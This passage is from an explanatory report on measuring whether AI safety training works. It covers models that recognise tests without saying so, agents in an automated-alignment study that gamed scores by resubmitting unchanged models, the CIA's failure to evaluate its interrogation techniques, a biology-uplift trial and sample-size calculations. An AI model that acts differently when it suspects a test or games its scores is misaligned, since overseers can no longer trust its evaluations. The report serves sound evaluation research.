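| Base model | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 0.2% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| Preference optimisation | 2.5% | 0.2% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Reasoning version | 3.2% | 0.2% | 6.1% | 0.1% |

Signs of awareness became more common after fine-tuning. Awareness can therefore change along with the behaviour that training is supposed to improve, which makes it a possible confounder. But the whole increase came from signs that the judge rated as weak or ambiguous, and explicit signs became slightly rarer. This change alone would not explain a large gain in a safety score.

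Models may recognise more tests than they mention, though. Heidari and colleagues also built a *probe*, a simple formula that uses a model's internal activity to distinguish test prompts from real users' messages. It did better than chance in all six models they studied. It could already separate the two in the OLMo base models, improved after supervised fine-tuning, and then stayed about the same. The probe's output correlated only weakly (below 0.19) with whether the model mentioned a test in its answer.

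The honesty test and the real conversations differ in subject and style, so the probe may have learned to detect those differences. A model can represent them without representing that somebody is checking its behaviour.

If a model usually recognises tests without saying so, discarding the answers that mention a test won't solve the problem. In the earlier example, suppose the trained model recognises 50 tests out of 100 but mentions only 10 of them. A developer who discards those 10 answers is left with 90, including 40 from tests the model recognised without saying so. The other 50 contain 5 cases of misbehaviour, so the rate is 5 out of 90, or about 5.6 per cent. Training still appears to have cut misbehaviour almost in half.

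A more direct approach is to change what the model believes about its situation. Baek and colleagues told models that they were talking to real users, then asked them whether they were in a test. The models still said yes 15 to 55 per cent of the time. They were 13 to 27 percentage points more likely to suspect a test when messages were written in the style of an AI researcher. Versions of the models that reason at length before answering were more suspicious than versions that don't. Asking the question may itself arouse suspicion, but the results suggest that a developer can't stop a model from suspecting a test just by telling it that it is in use.

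Another option is *steering*, which adjusts the model's internal activity directly. When Heidari and colleagues used their probe to push models towards the state associated with tests, the models mentioned tests more often. Pushing the other way had no consistent effect, perhaps because the models already mentioned tests so rarely. The internal signal can therefore influence what a model writes about being in a test. To find out whether safe behaviour depends on this signal, researchers would have to steer models before and after safety training and measure the misbehaviour itself.

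Recognising a test may also make a model behave worse. Baek and colleagues argue that models may misbehave in tests out of *sycophancy*, the tendency to give people what they seem to want, because safety researchers are interested in misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 per cent of the tests it recognises and 10 per cent of those it doesn't. Training that reduced the share it recognises from half to none would lower its overall rate of misbehaviour in tests from 15 per cent to 10 without making it safer in use.

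Part of their evidence is that models kept misbehaving in tests they seemed to recognise, when a model hiding bad intentions should have behaved well. They acknowledge that a sophisticated schemer might not change its behaviour every time it suspects a test. They also found that fine-tuning models to be more sycophantic made them more sensitive to signs of a test. This doesn't settle why models misbehave, but it means a reader can't assume that evaluation awareness always makes safety training look more effective than it is.

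### Experiments that measure the failure first

The most convincing evidence for safety training comes from measuring a failure in a model, training that model, and measuring the failure again. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did this for ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. The work came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the training methods and tried them on small open models, training for about half an hour per attempt.

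They scored each attempt by the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that improves from 60 to 80 out of 100 has closed half the gap to a perfect score. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents' overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each test. A geometric mean is zero if any result is zero, so a big gain on one test could not make up for no progress on another. For example, closing half the gap on two tests and none on a third would give an ordinary average of 33 per cent but a geometric mean of 0.

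These gains can't come from behaviour that was already there, because the formula subtracts it. Chen and colleagues also kept one test for each failure hidden from the agents. The leading method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden tests, and the best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents trained against only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others, so a gain on the test used to design the training would have been poor evidence on its own.

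To check for side effects, they rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's scores for general knowledge, maths or following instructions. This check only detects losses, so it would miss a safety gain that came from greater capability. Such a gain seems unlikely after half an hour of training, mostly on the model's own output, but comparing capability scores before and after training would show whether capability rose. In further experiments on larger models, they also rejected methods that increased evaluation awareness or refusals of harmless requests. This is the right precaution, but a check based on what a model writes would miss any test the model recognised without saying so.

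The leading score for each failure was the best of about 150, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases it upwards. Of the 1,601 methods, 39 involved cheating, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model for another chance at a lucky score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The safeguard was Petri, a separate audit in which an AI system holds long conversations with a model to bring out bad behaviour. Petri was not used to choose the methods for the small models, and the trained models did better on it for almost every failure.

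The agents' ideas also outscored those of 28 experienced safety researchers. This compares one source of training methods with another, so it isn't evidence about whether the training worked. The researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly.

Removing parts of the agents' own set-up was less informative. Their score on sycophancy fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent without a shared forum for their findings, and from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent without an initial literature review, but each condition had only one run. If both starting scores come from the same complete set-up, the gap between them is about as large as the drop without the forum, so that drop could be ordinary variation between runs.

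In one experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 created about 2,400 training examples for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on them, the checkpoint scored 65 per cent on Petri. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. These two scores alone don't show that 2,400 examples can produce most of the improvement of a much larger programme, because the checkpoint may already have scored well before it was trained on them.

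But the early checkpoint had already received some training on alignment-relevant data, so some of the 65 per cent is due to that training. The agent had also used Petri to choose the best of more than 50 attempts, so Petri was not the independent test it had been for the small models. A fairer comparison would test both versions with an audit that had played no part in training either of them. It would also have to cover more than these ten failures, since Anthropic's full training may have prevented others that nobody measured.

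Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains last through further reinforcement learning, and they describe their tests as only proxies for misbehaviour in real use. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated safety research could produce results that look compelling but contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Fixed tests protect against some of these errors, because an agent can't pass by writing a persuasive report, but they don't protect against flaws in the tests themselves. If a model recognised all the tests, including the hidden ones, every score could improve while its behaviour in ordinary use stayed the same.

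## Building the comparison before the intervention starts

In 2013 the CIA agreed "in full" with the Senate committee's criticism that it had never comprehensively analyzed how well its interrogation techniques worked. It also admitted a conflict of interest. Two contract psychologists had helped devise the techniques and used them on prisoners, and their company's contract then called on them to evaluate the techniques' effectiveness. The agency wrote that it had since taken steps to prevent "contractors grading their own work".

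The agency's medical office had noticed the problem much earlier. The CIA Inspector General's *Counterterrorism Detention and Interrogation Activities* (2004) records the office's early objection that the people applying the techniques were helping to assess their effectiveness. According to the same report, the two psychologists drew up the list of techniques and recommended using it. They may have been sincere, but the CIA paid their company $81 million before the contract ended in 2009, and they could have lost the work if they had judged the techniques ineffective.

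### What became of the 2004 recommendation

The Inspector General's report of 7 May 2004 recommended that the CIA review the effectiveness of each technique. It credited the detention programme as a whole with intelligence that had helped to identify and capture terrorists. But in a passage quoted in The Torture Database's *Special Review*, the Inspector General concluded that it was not so easy to measure whether particular techniques had produced information the agency might not have got otherwise.

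The agency never completed the review he had asked for. By 12 May, two senior officers had looked into the programme, relying on briefings from the people who ran it. These officers decided that testing the techniques would break the rules on human experimentation, but they still called the detainee programme a success. In 2005 the CIA asked two outsiders for a review, but of the entire programme. One relied heavily on the programme's staff for the facts and admitted lacking the expertise to judge the techniques, yet called the programme a "great success". The other found no objective way to answer the question.

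In 2007 interrogators used the techniques extensively on the CIA's last prisoner, Muhammad Rahim, and got no intelligence from him. An internal review of his case again called for a study of effectiveness, but the programme ended without one. In its 2013 reply, the CIA's review team recommended that the agency work out, within 90 days, how to assess its covert programmes regularly and rigorously.

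The reply also lists the obstacles to a study. Prisoners differed in personality, commitment and what they had to hide, and interrogators differed in skill. Everything about captivity was supposed to make prisoners comply, so it was hard to isolate the effect of one technique. The work was secret, analysts were scarce, and the agency considered an effective control group impractical. Officers relied instead on their own "before and after" observations, although they usually had hardly any time to observe a prisoner before the techniques began.

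These obstacles would have made a precise estimate impossible, but they didn't prevent the agency from keeping better records. It could have given the cables to a cleared official from outside the programme and asked for the date of each disclosure. The Senate committee's staff did this years later with the same cables. The CIA accepted that it should have tried harder despite the difficulties.

### Testing what ethics allows

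An agency can't ethically test whether torture works by randomly choosing which prisoners to torture. Prisoners can't freely consent, and the suffering is part of the treatment. Evidence that torture works wouldn't make it acceptable.

Ethics can limit milder experiments too. If a company has good evidence that a new model is safer for suicidal users, it shouldn't keep half of them on the old model for months just to measure the difference. It can give both models the same written scenarios instead.

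Researchers can, however, compare lawful ways of questioning people. Meissner and Brandon recall that a 2006 study by the Intelligence Science Board found almost no scientific support for the US government's interrogation practices. The government later set up the High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group, an interagency body that funds experiments on interviewing. Meissner, who helped coordinate this research, told Nesterak in *How Trust Leads to Truth* that the Senate study could never provide ground truth and that an experiment was the best way to test an approach. In an experiment, researchers can control what each volunteer knows, so they can count what the volunteer hides or invents.

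The usual comparison is with the *direct approach*, which *Effectiveness of Army Field Manual Interrogation Approaches* (Duke, Wood and colleagues, 2018) defines as straightforward questioning that doesn't try to influence the person's cooperation. One study, summarised in Human Rights First's *Important Articles on Interrogation*, compared direct questioning with two approaches from the US Army's manual that appeal to positive or negative emotions. Both emotional approaches seemed to get more information, from both guilty and innocent participants. Dando and Ormerod report that emotional framing also produced more admissions of complicity, though they may be describing the same experiment.

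People under questioning guess how much the interviewer already knows, and decide what to hold back accordingly. The Scharff technique, named after a German interrogator of the Second World War, makes use of this. If the interviewer is friendly and seems well informed, a person may reveal something new because they assume the interviewer already knows it. Researchers can compare the technique with the direct approach by counting the details each group reveals that are new to the interviewer. But Dando and Ormerod object that the technique has no consistent protocol, and that nobody had evaluated it in the field when they wrote. Without a consistent protocol, two experiments on the technique may be testing different things.

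Mock interrogations have limits. Volunteers can go home afterwards, have no comrades to betray, and are protecting a secret that may have been made up for the experiment, so a method that works on them could fail on a committed member of al-Qaeda. These experiments also can't show how well coercion works, since no ethical experiment includes it. They do suggest that the methods called "ordinary questioning" vary quite a bit in quality, so a fair test of any new method has to compare it with the best of them.

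### A trial with 153 laboratory novices

A complete trial is possible when the intervention is harmless to the participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory skills that someone could misuse to make a dangerous virus.

The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. Both groups spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Massachusetts, working on five tasks without guidance. The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core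 tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus that carried a fluorescent marker.

Four people in the language model group (5.2 per cent) completed all three, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. Without the internet group, the first figure might have suggested that AI had enabled a few complete beginners to master the core steps of making a virus. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

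The comparison also changes what a high score means. In the language model group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, but so did 55.3 per cent of the internet group. The 13.5-point difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It became significant, at 79.7 per cent against 62.5, when Hong and colleagues counted only the 128 people who had attended nearly every session. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because if AI affected who kept coming, the people who remained in the two groups may no longer have been alike.

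Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that people using a language model were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the preregistered main outcome. Partial progress also suggests a benefit. The researchers tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the language model group reached the step. A modest benefit seems likely, although the interval includes no benefit.

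Asking the participants would not have settled whether the language models helped. Over the weeks, people with the models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that they would have helped.

All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the trial can't show how much a current one would help. A new trial would also need its own internet group, because search results and online tutorials change, and the 6.6 per cent from 2025 may no longer describe what a beginner can do without AI.

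### How many cases a comparison needs

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without a language model and 40.4 per cent with one, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. The tasks turned out much harder than expected. At the success rate they observed without AI, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

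That chance is called *power*. Researchers commonly aim for 80 per cent, which means that a study would detect a real effect of the chosen size four times out of five. For two equal groups and a yes-or-no outcome, the number of cases needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the success rate without the intervention and p₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent and the 0.84 provides the 80 per cent power. To detect a rise from 50 to 60 per cent, the calculation is

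7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 385 cases per group

| Rate without the intervention | Rate with it | Cases per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | about 1,560 |
| 50% | 60% | about 385 |
| 50% | 70% | about 90 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | about 320 |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it. Detecting a doubling of the success rate in the internet group (last row) would take a trial about four times the size of the actual one.

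The CIA held too few prisoners to measure the techniques' effect precisely. It used them on 39 men and not on the other 80. Even if the two groups had been alike, and half the men would have talked without the techniques, a comparison could have reliably detected only an effect of about 25 percentage points or more. Differences between individual prisoners could easily have hidden a smaller effect.

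A developer testing a language model has a much easier job, because they can run thousands of prompts cheaply and give both versions the same ones. If the new version passes and the old one fails on 15 per cent of all the prompts, and the reverse happens on 5 per cent, the net gain is 10 points. About 155 prompts are enough to detect that gain with 80 per cent power. With separate prompts for each version, the developer would need 385 per version. The prompts have to cover different questions, since 155 rewordings of one question are closer to one case than to 155.

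### The minimum record

Anyone who expects to claim credit for an intervention should set up the following before it starts:

- A written definition of the intervention, the outcome and what counts as success. The CIA's approved waterboard technique used a small amount of water, but the CIA Inspector General found that interrogators had poured on large volumes continuously, so a study would have had to say which version it was judging. If a criterion has to change, the change should come before anyone knows which group it favours. Hong and colleagues lowered the threshold for producing the virus after the trial ended but before they learned who was in which group, and they disclosed it.
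- The date of every result and, for a model, the exact version tested.
- The last checkpoint before the intervention, along with the filters and instructions that surrounded it.
- A comparison group, chosen while people are still willing to go without the intervention. METR's second experiment with programmers came too late for some of them.
- Every run, including failed and abandoned ones, with the reason for leaving any of them out of the main result.
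- An assessor who neither designed the intervention nor profits from its success, and who preferably doesn't know which cases received it.

The novice trial is a thorough example of the last item. An independent statistician made the random draw. Two couriers who had no part in designing the study or judging the results collected the samples and mixed the two groups' work together before anyone assessed it. The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, which had a representative on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues state that the funders gave advice but had no authority over the design. The team registered the main outcome in advance, which makes this claim easier to believe because it left less room to choose a convenient result afterwards.

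### Whether outside evaluators will get earlier checkpoints

AI developers have promised outsiders more access, so one of those outsiders could serve as the independent assessor. Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation assess their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had similar agreements and renegotiated them.

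"Early" here means before the model's public release. Under the reported terms, a company could keep that promise by supplying only the finished model, without the checkpoint from before its safety training.

Some evaluators have received more than the version meant for release. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations on early checkpoints since GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that outside assessors of GPT-5 Thinking received early checkpoints as well as the release candidates. It also lists access to a base model or a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Such a model could be a useful baseline for safety training if it came from the same line of development as the released model.

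An early checkpoint may still come too late to serve as a baseline. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that METR got its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the release. By then the model may already have had most of its safety training, so comparing that checkpoint with the final version would measure only the last few weeks of changes. Assessors may also have little time for testing. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, had eight days for two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. miclchen also points out that Microsoft, whose staff tested several GPT-5 checkpoints, is not an independent assessor because it is OpenAI's largest investor.

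OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about safety measures as well as capabilities. To check a claim about a safety measure, an evaluator needs access to the model with and without that measure. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for developers, warns that without deeper access, outsiders may soon struggle to verify claims about the risk of losing control of AI. Apollo would benefit from that access, but its point applies to any claim that safety training reduced a risk.

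An agreement could name, in a sentence or two, the checkpoint the evaluator will receive and the stage of training it comes from. It should do so before anyone sees the scores, so the developer can't pick an unusually bad checkpoint as the baseline.
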